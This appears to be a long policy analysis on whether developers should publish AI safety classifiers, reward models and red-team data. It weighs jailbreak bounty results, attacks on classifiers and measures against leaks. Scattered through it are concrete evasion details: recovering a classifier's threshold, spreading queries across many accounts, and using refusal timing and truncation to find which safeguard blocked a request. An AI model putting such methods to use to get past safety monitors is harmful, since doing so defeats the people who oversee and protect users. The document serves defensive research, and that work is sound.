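In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported serious vulnerabilities per query, counting an attack as serious if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the previous generation of classifiers and one in 198,000 queries to the new production system, the latter over about 1,736 hours. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand queries, but the new rate is based on a single discovery. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. Results also depend on the testers' skill. Experts working outside the bounty programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version that had withstood the programme's own participants.

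All these tests changed the defence while the attackers' access stayed much the same, so their results are a baseline for measuring the effect of a leak, not a measurement of it.

Baselines can also come from people who were attacking something else. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied monitors that need little extra compute because they reuse the chat model's own computations. Some of their test data came from people who had attacked other models without knowing about these monitors. The researchers caution that nobody had attacked the monitors directly, and that the ones that read a model's activations might hold up worse if someone did. Testers of the January 2026 production system did directly attack a monitor of this kind, but only in combination with a separate classifier.

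For the verdicts arm, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers raised the average score on harmful questions from 0% without the attack to 25.5% with it. This rise doesn't measure what the verdicts contributed, because the 0% isn't the score that equally skilled people would have achieved in the same time without verdicts.

The evidence that seeing classifier scores helps attackers is a developer's impression. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that giving government testers direct access to the scores helped them find vulnerabilities faster. This is plausible, since a score reveals much more than a verdict. But Anthropic had no control group, and it also gave the testers unguarded models, design documents and lists of known weaknesses, any of which could explain the faster discovery.

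Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, who had Llama 2's full weights, succeeded on 70% of attempts by attacking a classifier drawn from half the model, compared with 22% by attacking the whole model directly. This shows that someone who already has a chat model's weights can use them more effectively. Of the figures for full weights, these are the most likely to mislead, because the 48-point difference can be mistaken for the uplift from having a safety classifier. The attacker has the same weights in both cases, and the classifier is extracted from them. Measuring the effect of leaking a separate classifier would require comparing attackers who have that classifier with attackers who don't.

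The reward-stealing study comes closest to testing a related public model, but it didn't include a developer's real reward model. The study that copied commercial guardrails didn't measure bypasses.

A small trial in Anthropic's safeguards report has the right structure, though it tested a jailbreak, not a leaked classifier. Twenty-four people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology had to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. Anthropic split them into three equal groups. One had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's working jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet search group, even though it had an extra day because of technical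 problems.

The trial is a warning that getting past a safeguard doesn't guarantee useful help. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak badly degraded the model's answers, but cautioned that other jailbreaks might not. With eight people in each group, the trial was more likely than not to miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation, so it can't rule out that the jailbreak gave a moderate advantage.

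### How a test can mislead

Many studies count an attack as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues note that this works less well on newer models, which often don't refuse in set phrases. This kind of keyword check can also hide real uplift by counting harmless answers as successes. If a fifth of all attempts in the earlier example produced vague, harmless answers that were counted this way, the rates would become 25% and 32%. The difference would still be 7 points, but the interval would widen to about −2 to 16, which includes zero.

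Keyword grading can also show uplift where there is none. Someone with a classifier's weights can keep rewording a request until it passes, and the easiest way to make it pass may be to remove whatever made it harmful. The answer then contains no dangerous information, but keyword grading counts it as a success because it contains no refusal.

More careful grading has a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the checklist. Some reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others elicited very long answers that earned marks for their length. When the researchers replayed a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% produced answers with enough marks to count as harmful. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, and the two classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. Without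 the 16% figure for comparison, a reader might credit the classifiers with stopping the other 99.5%, when most of those prompts wouldn't have produced harmful answers anyway.

A developer could also change the result considerably by changing a few questions. Only four reports answered the hardest of the ten questions at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest. The questions should therefore match what an attacker would need to know.

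A weak baseline inflates uplift. Testers in the control group should have the best public tools and enough time to use them, because real attackers would. For instance, the gap between 22% and 70% on Llama 2 would shrink if a better direct attack raised the 22%. A very high baseline limits how much uplift success rates can show. If the control group already succeeds on 95% of attempts, an artifact can add at most 5 percentage points, although it could still save an attacker many hours.

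Tests also mislead when the attackers don't adapt to the defence. Anthropic's safeguards report describes retraining a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of its red-teaming data, which cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. But the attackers had written those later attacks against the old classifier and had no chance to respond to the new one. More recently, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that the classifier stops the known technique, but it is weak evidence about what the technique's inventors could do next.

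A test's result can also depend on how it defines success. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic classed the jailbreak behind the government's action as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and continued to claim that nobody had found a universal one. A test that counts only universal jailbreaks would have recorded this attack as a failure, even though a government thought it serious enough to act on.

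Some advice for testing safeguards doesn't suit an uplift test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests giving testers full knowledge of the defences, or loosening the thresholds, to make up for the extra effort a real attacker might make. It also recommends keeping the testers separate from the people who built the defence, so that they don't share blind spots. Giving testers extra advantages makes sense when the aim is to find out whether a system can withstand a determined attacker, but in an uplift test, giving every group full knowledge would remove the difference the test is meant to measure. A developer who needs to measure both uplift and resistance to attack should run a separate test for each.

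### Finding failures before attackers do

Developers can use learned models of failure themselves. If a system fails once in 10,000 cases, random testing takes 10,000 tests on average to find one failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict which situations would make an AI agent fail, then tested the agent mostly in those situations. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, so the predictor learned from related agents that failed more often. In simulated driving and in the control of a simulated humanoid, the method found failures and estimated their frequency in minutes to hours instead of days.

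Testing mainly the riskiest cases would make a system look worse than it is, so the method corrects for how it chose them. If a case $x$ occurs naturally with probability $p(x)$ and the tester picks it with probability $q(x)$, each failure counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{fail}(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose one case in 10,000 fails, and a predictor picks out 1% of cases that contain 90% of the failures. About one in 111 of the picked cases then fails. A tester might run half the tests on the picked cases and half on the rest. Each failure among the picked cases then has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and each failure elsewhere has a weight of $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. Adding up these weights and dividing by the number of tests gives, on average, the true rate of one in 10,000.

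The tests on everything else are essential because the predictor may have learned the older agents' weaknesses and missed new ones. Without those tests, the estimate would leave out a tenth of the failures here, and could leave out far more with a worse predictor. The correction also assumes that the tester knows how often each case occurs naturally. That assumption is doubtful for a safety classifier under attack, because attackers choose unusual inputs. A predictor is therefore more reliable for finding weaknesses that attackers could exploit than for estimating how often attacks will succeed.

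*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for monitoring real traffic in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation for harm immediately after it responds. The assessment includes the type of harm and a priority for human review. Like Uesato and colleagues' predictor, the method directs limited attention to the most likely failures, but it judges conversations that have already happened. It takes little extra computing because Claude has already processed the conversation.

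On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This result is more persuasive than the percentages, which measure agreement with another classifier and can't reveal harm that both missed. If one conversation in 1,000 were potentially harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and nearly 10,000 false ones, so the priority score matters as much as the flag.

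A good failure predictor is also a safety model that an attacker would want. It ranks inputs by how likely they are to defeat the system, so an attacker who has it can skip much of the searching that the tests above measured in hours. A developer that builds one should add it to the inventory of sensitive files and measure its uplift the same way, by comparing a group of testers who have the predictor with a group who don't.

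## Whether to publish, share or withhold a safety model

A developer usually has to decide whether to publish a safety model before anyone has measured the uplift it would give. Withholding it is the easier mistake to correct, because the developer can still release the model later but can't recall published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update made the chat model GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

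Withholding a safety model has downsides too, though they are harder to see. Companies that can't build their own go without one, and flaws that an outsider might have reported remain.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Enemies capture equipment and engineers change jobs, so a design rarely stays secret for long. A key is short, and its owners can change it whenever they suspect a leak. If security depends only on the key, they can publish the design and let other experts look for flaws.

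The principle works because the key contains enough secret information to protect everything else. A modern key often has 128 bits, so an attacker who knows the whole design still faces $2^{128}$ possibilities. A safety classifier has no equivalent. Its threshold can be secret, but a threshold between 0 and 1, set to two decimal places, has only about 100 possible values, or

$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

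An attacker with the weights can find it by halving the range, which takes about seven verdicts from the live system.

Replacing a classifier also achieves less than replacing a key. An old key is useless once its owner picks a new one at random, but a retrained classifier has learned from much the same examples as its predecessor, so it will probably repeat some of the same errors. If an attacker has prepared 100 inputs that get past the old version and 30 of them also get past the new one, retraining has removed 70% of the attacker's advantage. Retraining also takes much more work than changing a key, because the developer has to find the errors, collect examples that correct them, and check that the new version doesn't block more harmless content.

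Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason not to rely on a classifier staying secret, but it doesn't show that publishing the classifier is safe. Some protections, such as account bans, human review and a second classifier that runs only on the operator's servers, still work after a leak because an attacker can't copy them and practise in private. A developer with several of these can safely publish more than a developer whose only defence is the classifier.

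The argument for openness also relies on outside testing, but the evidence that this helps is mixed even for ordinary software. Park and Park proved that openness helps in a mathematical model where well-meaning people also search for flaws. However, *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) cites an empirical comparison that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities.

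### The case for secrecy

Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that AI models benefit from openness even less than software does. They consider language models whose developers publish the weights, training data and training code. People can read source code and rebuild a program to check that it matches the published code. But nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights, and retraining a large model to check its origin is too expensive and wouldn't reproduce the same weights anyway.

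Language models are also harder to patch than ordinary software. A typical software patch changes a few lines of code, but light retraining of a language model often fails to remove a vulnerability and sometimes only hides it better, so a reliable fix may mean training the model again from scratch. Software users also install patches to protect themselves, whereas someone who misuses a chat model harms other people and has no reason to install an update that would stop them.

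How well this argument applies to a safety model depends on what an attacker does with the old copy. An old chat model keeps answering harmful requests for anyone who has it, but an old safety classifier helps with evasion only as long as the live one resembles it. The patching argument is therefore weaker where a company runs the classifier on its own servers and can retrain it. It applies fully to reversal, which retraining doesn't prevent. It also applies when other companies have downloaded the classifier and don't install the new version.

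Classifiers that filter training data are especially hard to repair, because a replacement protects only future models. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which attackers who knew how such a filter worked could plant harmful data that got past it.

Publishing a safety classifier's training data could also reveal which languages it handles poorly. Chat models tend to be easier to jailbreak in languages that are rare in their training data, and classifiers may have the same weakness. Anyone with the data can see which languages are rare.

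The paper's evidence on leaked safeguards is thinner. Zingg and colleagues write that earlier work has given "some evidence" that access to a model's guardrails can raise the success rate of attacks. They cite three studies from 2025. One covers evasion of systems that detect jailbreaks and planted instructions, one covers attackers who adapt to a defence, and one proposes a defence that varies the prompt. The last is at best indirect evidence about leaks. Zingg and colleagues don't estimate how much access to guardrails helps attackers, and they ask for research measuring the risk from each published component.

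They do give a reason to doubt that defenders will find flaws first. Finding a vulnerability in a language model currently depends mostly on how much computing someone will pay for, and an attacker gains directly from paying. This argument seems right for a classifier that nobody is responsible for maintaining, but it is less convincing for a developer that pays outsiders to attack its system, as Anthropic has done.

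The paper also doesn't recommend secrecy in every case. It says that much of what is known about vulnerabilities in closed models comes from research on open ones, and it advises developers to consider weights, data and training code separately.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice in its *Machine learning principles*, which it updated in May 2024. Under the heading "Minimise an adversary's knowledge", the agency warns that details of a model's performance, design and training data can all help an attacker. Even naming the public model a product was built from is a risk, because attacks can transfer between models built from the same one.

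Despite its heading, the principle allows organisations to publish. It recommends setting up a review for anything they plan to release, including marketing material and academic papers, and weighing the benefit to the wider community against the risk. The same document urges providers to embrace "radical transparency and accountability". It also recommends considering where a model might be used in future, which matters if a classifier built to filter forum posts is later used to guard a more dangerous product. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning, which the principles don't specifically cover, so developers have to extend the principles to these models.

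### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released two safety classifiers, a larger and a smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and deploy them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the models receive a written policy at run time, together with the content to judge, and produce a chain of reasoning and then a conclusion. A gaming forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site could supply one on fake reviews. An ordinary safety classifier has to infer the rule from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the written policy, so a change of policy requires new examples and more training.

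Because the model reads its policy at run time, an attacker who downloads the weights doesn't know which policy a particular company uses, and the company can rewrite it in minutes, without any training, to close gaps. But most companies prohibit many of the same things, so an attacker can write a plausible policy and practise against that. Nolan also describes attacks that trick a classifier into disregarding its policy. These exploit flaws in how the model applies the policy, so they could work whatever it contains, and editing the text might not stop them.

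OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of the approach behind its internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. In some recent product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing. To save computing, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm, then sends only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner.

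OpenAI has therefore published one model, gpt-oss-safeguard, and deployed another, Safety Reasoner. The two are about equally accurate on public tests. On a moderation dataset from 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot, Safety Reasoner scored marginally higher. An attacker needs to know whether the two models make the same mistakes. Similar overall scores don't show this, because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time could share all of their errors or none.

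OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives. The reasoning it displays lets a developer see how it reached a decision, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). That reasoning should be read with caution, though, because OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists "hallucinated chains of thought" among the safety challenges OpenAI observed.

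#### Outside views of the release

Nolan collected reactions from outside researchers in the week after the release. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thought the release could help attackers as well as defenders, and expected it to make these classifiers and similar safeguards easier to bypass. The risk to similar safeguards is more serious for OpenAI, because its own products don't depend on the published model.

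Vasilios Mavroudis, a research scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, accepted that sharing might cause "some kind of short-term pain" but expected it to produce stronger defences in the long term. He thought OpenAI probably considered the risk to its main models low, since it has other safeguards and teams that keep testing them. He also thought the release would help small companies that couldn't train such a model themselves. The long-term benefit depends on people repairing the flaws they find and on users installing the repaired version, which nobody can make them do once they have their own copies.

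Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that determined attackers would probably succeed anyway. His group had accidentally found a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He concluded that it was useful to publish tools that stop less determined people.

Trager's argument holds as long as the baseline is that high, because it leaves little room for uplift. But in results reported in January 2026, testers of Anthropic's production system for blocking weapons-related content rarely succeeded, so a leak could add much more there. The argument can also stop holding after the weights are public. A developer that publishes a classifier because its defences are weak can't withdraw the weights once those defences improve, though it can deploy a different classifier.

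John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, one organisation's idea of safety may become fixed. Letting each company write its own policy answers part of this objection, but the model's training still influences how it interprets the policy, including what it classifies as serious harm.

#### What outside tests found in biology

Publishing a classifier lets outsiders find out what it misses. The French AI company Mistral released a classifier called Shieldstral without results for major biosecurity tasks, and within days the biology software company LatchBio tested it and five other classifiers. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports results on 33 tasks that a classifier should flag and 40 routine research tasks.

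| Classifier | Dangerous tasks it flagged | Routine tasks it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 flagged more of the dangerous tasks than the other two did, but it also blocked more than half of the legitimate research. The others flagged a slightly smaller share of the dangerous tasks than of the routine ones, so they did no better than guessing on this test.

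The test had only 33 tasks, so the 24% for gpt-oss-safeguard has a 95% interval of about 13% to 41%. LatchBio also included raw data files in the input, and some of the classifiers may never have been trained on such files. Most of the classifiers were not designed mainly for biology. LatchBio gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy only a few sentences long, and a more detailed one might have worked better. The figures apply to single classifiers, not to complete products such as OpenAI's, which use several safeguards together.

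Even with those limits, the results are useful to a company that was about to rely on one of these classifiers for biology. They are also useful to an attacker, but anyone could have run the same test. This kind of diagnosis is much harder with closed systems. When LatchBio previously tested the major commercial services, it could see that a request had failed but not which safeguard had stopped it.

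The results also suggest that reversing these classifiers would gain an attacker little in biology. Given one dangerous task and one routine task, Shieldstral scored the dangerous one higher only about 41% of the time, so someone who used its ranking to look for dangerous biology would do worse than by picking at random. A more accurate biology classifier would be more useful both to the companies that run it and to anyone who reverses it, so the case for publishing this kind of model may weaken as it gets better.

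### Options between publishing and withholding

#### Publish the policy but not the weights

Publishing a policy lets users learn the rules and lets outsiders notice gaps in them. In March 2026 OpenAI released six policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. In OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), Robbie Torney of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media says many developers had been starting from scratch. The policies give developers a starting point, though OpenAI says its internal policies are more extensive.

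Publishing the full policy works well for subjects such as violence or harassment, where the rules contain little that an attacker doesn't know, but less well for weapons. A weapons policy precise enough for a classifier to apply may have to name the topics that matter most, which would show an attacker what to look for. In such areas, a developer can publish a summary and show the full text only to experts.

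#### Publish the test results but not the model

OpenAI took a more restrictive approach with a classifier it announced on 16 November 2026, which detects previously unseen images of child sexual abuse. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents it as one of several new OpenAI child-safety tools. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), organisations can use the classifier free of charge, but they must apply, and OpenAI approves only those that can review flagged content and report it to the US clearing house for such reports. ROOST, a non-profit organisation that makes open safety tools, offers free software that does both, so small platforms can qualify.

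On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published a model card describing how the classifier works and how well it performs, including its training data, accuracy in tests and in live use, performance across demographic groups, and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers for this work, and that the makers of those classifiers had been reluctant to be the first to publish evidence of their classifiers' performance. They argue that the card gives platforms the information they need to use the classifier effectively.

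The different treatment of OpenAI's two releases makes sense. A general classifier that applies any policy is useful to thousands of companies and contains little specialised knowledge of harm, whereas one that recognises new abuse images contains a great deal of it. Someone could also try to use that classifier's scores to guide an image generator towards such images. Restricting access to it keeps most of the benefit, because the organisations that need it can meet the conditions. A model card that lists limitations gives attackers some help, as the NCSC warns. A developer can reduce that help by reporting error rates for broad groups of content and withholding details of specific failures until it has fixed them.

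Casper and colleagues support this separation. They argue that openness about research, methods and evaluations matters as well as openness about weights.

#### Publish one model and deploy another

A developer can publish one safety model and protect its live system with a different, private one, as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. This protects the live system only if most inputs that defeat the public model fail against the private one. To check, the developer can ask testers to find inputs that get past the public model, then try those inputs on the private model. If 40 of 50 also work there, publishing the first model has largely exposed the second. If 3 of 50 do, the exposure is small, provided attackers would have found about as many working inputs without the public model.

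A developer can make the two models' errors differ by starting them from different parent models and training them on different examples. The NCSC's warning about shared parents is a good reason to do so. But if few errors carry over, a researcher who finds a flaw in the public model has probably learned little about the one that protects users, so the developer can't get the full security benefit of two unlike models and also claim that public testing has checked its live system.

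Keeping a classifier secret makes little sense when it comes with a downloadable chat model. As Casper and colleagues point out, someone who runs the chat model on their own computer can switch off an external filter. An attacker has no need to study a filter they can remove. Publishing the classifier helps honest companies that run the chat model for their own customers.

#### Give vetted evaluators access

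A developer can let selected outsiders test a model that it withholds from everyone else. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for these evaluators. At the lowest level, they can query the model and see its answers, but get minimal information about it. At the middle level, they also see some internal values, such as the model's probabilities, and get substantial documentation. At the highest level, they get comprehensive information and full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it.

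The paper covers testing AI models for dangerous abilities, but a developer can adapt its access levels to a safety model. Evaluators would get verdicts at the lowest level, scores at the middle level, and the ability to run experiments on the weights at the highest. The middle level is probably enough to check error rates across many kinds of content. A developer might reserve the highest level for a classifier that guards against mass-casualty weapons, where an undiscovered flaw matters most.

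Charnock and colleagues recognise that access to safety classifiers would show evaluators how to get past them, and that this information could help attackers if it leaked. They suggest precautions from other industries:

- tools that let evaluators run experiments through an interface without holding the weights
- temporary accounts that switch themselves off
- logs of what each evaluator opened and did
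- secure rooms for reading sensitive documents
- legal agreements on confidentiality

These precautions take staff time, and evaluators need enough time to do their work. Two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's chat models, before its release. A short test can find flaws, but it is weak evidence that none remain.

Evaluators also need to know that the model they are testing is the one in use. Zingg and colleagues warn that a government could approve components that a company doesn't run, and suggest unannounced checks. A developer could record a cryptographic hash of the classifier at the time of the test, and an inspector could later compare it with the hash of the file on the company's servers.

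Vetted access gives the developer most of the benefit of outside testing, but it doesn't help a small company that needs its own classifier unless the developer also offers one as a service or releases a different model.

### What the law lets developers leave out

The two main sets of rules on frontier AI transparency concern documents, and neither requires a company to publish a safety model's weights. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, asks developers of the most capable models to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Developers may remove material that would undermine their safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Commission's AI Office receives fuller versions.

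California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and to publish a report when they release a new model. The developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

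Both sets of rules therefore leave room to withhold a threshold, a hidden list or a description of an unfixed flaw. Explaining redactions is good practice even where California's requirement to do so doesn't apply. Readers who aren't told that a company has withheld its threshold may assume that the document is complete, when they could have asked for error rates instead.

The EU code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what this means in practice, and they propose their three levels as an interpretation. The code therefore doesn't yet settle how much of a safety classifier a developer should let evaluators see.

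### Deciding for each artifact

Uplift is only one part of the decision. A small uplift can matter a great deal if the harm is severe or if the artifact stays useful for years. As a rough guide, the extra harm from publishing an artifact is

$$A \times (p_1 - p_0) \times T \times H$$

where $A$ is the number of serious attempts per year, $p_1 - p_0$ is the uplift, $T$ is the number of years the artifact stays useful, and $H$ is the harm from one success.

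Suppose a developer publishes a harassment classifier. Attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, publication raises their success rate by 2 percentage points, and retraining ends that advantage after three months. Publication then causes 50 extra cases of harassment. If small forums that adopt the classifier prevent 5,000 cases a year, publishing it is clearly worthwhile.

Suppose the classifier covers weapons, with the same uplift but only four attempts a year. If retraining ends the attackers' advantage after three months, the expected number of extra successes is 0.02, or about a one in 50 chance of one. If the attackers use the classifier for reversal, retraining doesn't help, and the expected number over ten years is 0.8. The developer should withhold the classifier in either case, because few small companies need it and a single success could kill many people.

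These numbers are invented, and a real developer would know none of them precisely, but the calculation still helps identify which unknown matters most. For everyday harms, it is often the benefit to other companies. For weapons, it is usually whether the artifact would help with reversal, because that determines how long the damage lasts.

The table lists ratings for the main artifacts based on this reasoning. The ratings are judgements, and a developer should replace the uplift column with its own measurements where it has them. Where the harm is severe and nobody has measured the uplift, the table lists restricted access as the recommendation, since the developer can relax the restrictions later. Copies on users' devices need the same rating as a published model.

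| Artifact | Severity of harm | Likely uplift | Replaceable after release? | Benefit to defenders | Recommended handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and error rates | Low | Low, unless they identify specific failures | Not applicable | High | Publish; hold back unfixed failures |
| Policy on everyday harms | Low | Low | Easily | High | Publish |
| Detailed policy on weapons | Severe | Moderate | No | Moderate | Publish a summary; share the rest with vetted experts |
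| Classifier for everyday harms | Moderate | Moderate where it is the only defence | Partly | High | Publish, and deploy a different one |
| Classifier for weapons or child abuse images | Severe | Unmeasured | Not against reversal | High for a few organisations | Withhold the weights; give approved users and evaluators access |
| Classifier that filters training data | Varies | Moderate for planting harmful data | Only for future models | Moderate | Publish the method; withhold the weights until training ends |
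| General reward model | Low to moderate | Low if public models rank harm as well | Not against reversal | High for research | Publish after comparing it with public models |
| Reward model that ranks dangerous answers accurately | Severe | Unmeasured, possibly high | No | Low outside the developer | Withhold |
| Preference and red-team data | Up to severe | High for working attacks | No | High | Publish screened examples of everyday harms; withhold working attacks |
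| Hidden lists | Depends on the entries | High for disclosure | No | Low | Publish the categories; withhold the entries |
| Threshold | Same as its classifier | Low by itself | Quickly | Low | Withhold; publish the error rates it produces |
| Internal probe | Same as the main model | Low without the main model's weights | Usually | Moderate | Publish the method; withhold the probe |
| Failure predictor | Up to severe | Unmeasured, possibly high | Partly | High for testers | Share with vetted testers |
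| Old versions | Same as the original | Depends on how many errors remain | No | Low | Treat as current until tests show that attacks no longer transfer |

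## How to limit what a deployed safety model reveals

Even when a developer withholds a safety model's weights, every response from the deployed model gives outsiders some information about it. The developer can reduce how much each response reveals and how many responses an attacker can collect, but nearly every way of doing so makes the product worse for some honest users.

### What a response contains

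Returning a verdict without a score is the easiest protection. An attacker needs roughly ten times as many verdicts as scores to copy a linear filter, and few chat users need the score. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), an earlier edition of the agency's guidance, recommends giving each type of user only the detail they need and keeping the rest for internal audit. Customers who do need a score could get a rounded one. A score with two decimal places carries up to 6.6 bits of information, whereas "low", "medium" or "high" carries at most 1.6.

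Some customers want to choose how strict the filter is. If the operator offers three settings, someone who submits the same text under all three learns which of four ranges its score falls in, even if the filter returns only verdicts. The operator can prevent this by letting each account change its setting only occasionally.

Category labels such as "weapons" or "harassment" also help attackers. With 12 categories, a response can carry up to 3.7 bits of information instead of one. The greatest danger is that a label can reveal what the filter protects. If a filter blocks a lunch invitation without explanation, the sender may assume the filter made a mistake, but the label "unreleased product" confirms that the message contains a listed codename. Operators need labels internally, for example to show a helpline to someone who mentions self-harm, but they can act on a label without returning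 it.

Hiding a classifier's scores doesn't help if its token probabilities stay visible, since many classifiers derive the score from them. A chat model's token probabilities are sensitive too, because the reward-stealing attack relied on them. Removing them inconveniences developers who use them to judge how confident the model is in an answer, and an attacker can still estimate them by querying the model repeatedly.

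An attacker may also be able to get hidden text out of a model indirectly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes people who extracted the private reasoning its models write before answering. They manipulated their interactions with the models until the reasoning could be reproduced, without breaking any encryption or entering a database. If a safety classifier reasons in words, its developer should therefore keep that reasoning away from the chat model, which might repeat it.

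Anthropic has measured how much hiding a chat model's detailed reasoning hinders a rival trying to copy it. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a standard test of fixing software bugs, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The summaries made the copy worse, but it was still capable. Showing only verdicts will probably also hinder attackers without stopping them, since the UK AI Security Institute got past deployed classifiers using only their verdicts.

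#### Making a block look like a refusal

An operator can also hide which component rejected a request. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 harmful requests. The classifier blocks 600, and the chat model refuses 300 of the rest. If both return the same message, the attacker sees 900 refusals and can't tell which came from the classifier. If the attacker then trains a copy of the classifier on those responses, 300 of the labels will be wrong.

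This does less to prevent evasion, because an attacker who wants an answer has to get past both components. It is also hard to do well. A refusal that always has the same wording, or always arrives unusually fast, reveals that it came from the classifier. A classifier that cuts an answer off midway, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do, shows roughly where the score crossed the threshold. The operator could hold back the whole answer until the classifier has checked it, but everyone would wait longer.

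Hiding whether the classifier or the chat model refused a request also deprives honest users of information. Someone whose harmless request triggered the classifier may conclude that the chat model can't do the task, and a developer testing a product can't tell which part to fix. One neutral notice for both kinds of refusal is better than writing the classifier's refusals in the chat model's voice, because it hides the source without giving users a false explanation.

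### Limits on queries and accounts

Rate limits slow every attack that needs many answers. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives them as an example of how to make a model harder to reverse engineer through its interface. One spam-filter attack needed 25,000 verdicts to disguise a single message. At 100 messages a day, that would take 250 days on one account, but only one day on 250 accounts. How well a rate limit works therefore depends on how well the operator controls who can open accounts. Rate limits also hinder honest customers with heavy traffic, such as a forum that checks every post, so these customers need higher limits and closer identity checks.

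Counting flagged requests is more selective, because most honest users have few. If a copy needs $F$ flagged answers and an account closes after $k$ of them, the attacker needs

$$\frac{F}{k}$$

accounts. For 5,000 flagged answers, closing accounts after 20 flags means the attacker needs 250 accounts. Closing them after 5 raises that to 1,000.

Either number might deter someone working alone, but not a large organisation. In the extraction campaigns against Claude, Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. With a limit of 5 flagged answers per account, that reseller could still collect 100,000, enough for 20 copies. Allowed answers are also informative, and an attacker may be able to collect more of those and fewer flagged ones, so the operator should watch the total number of queries too.

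#### Linking accounts

The number of accounts an attacker needs rises much faster if the operator can tell which accounts belong together. Suppose the operator recognises groups of 50 linked accounts and closes a whole group after 20 flags in total. Collecting 5,000 flagged answers then takes 250 groups, or 12,500 accounts.

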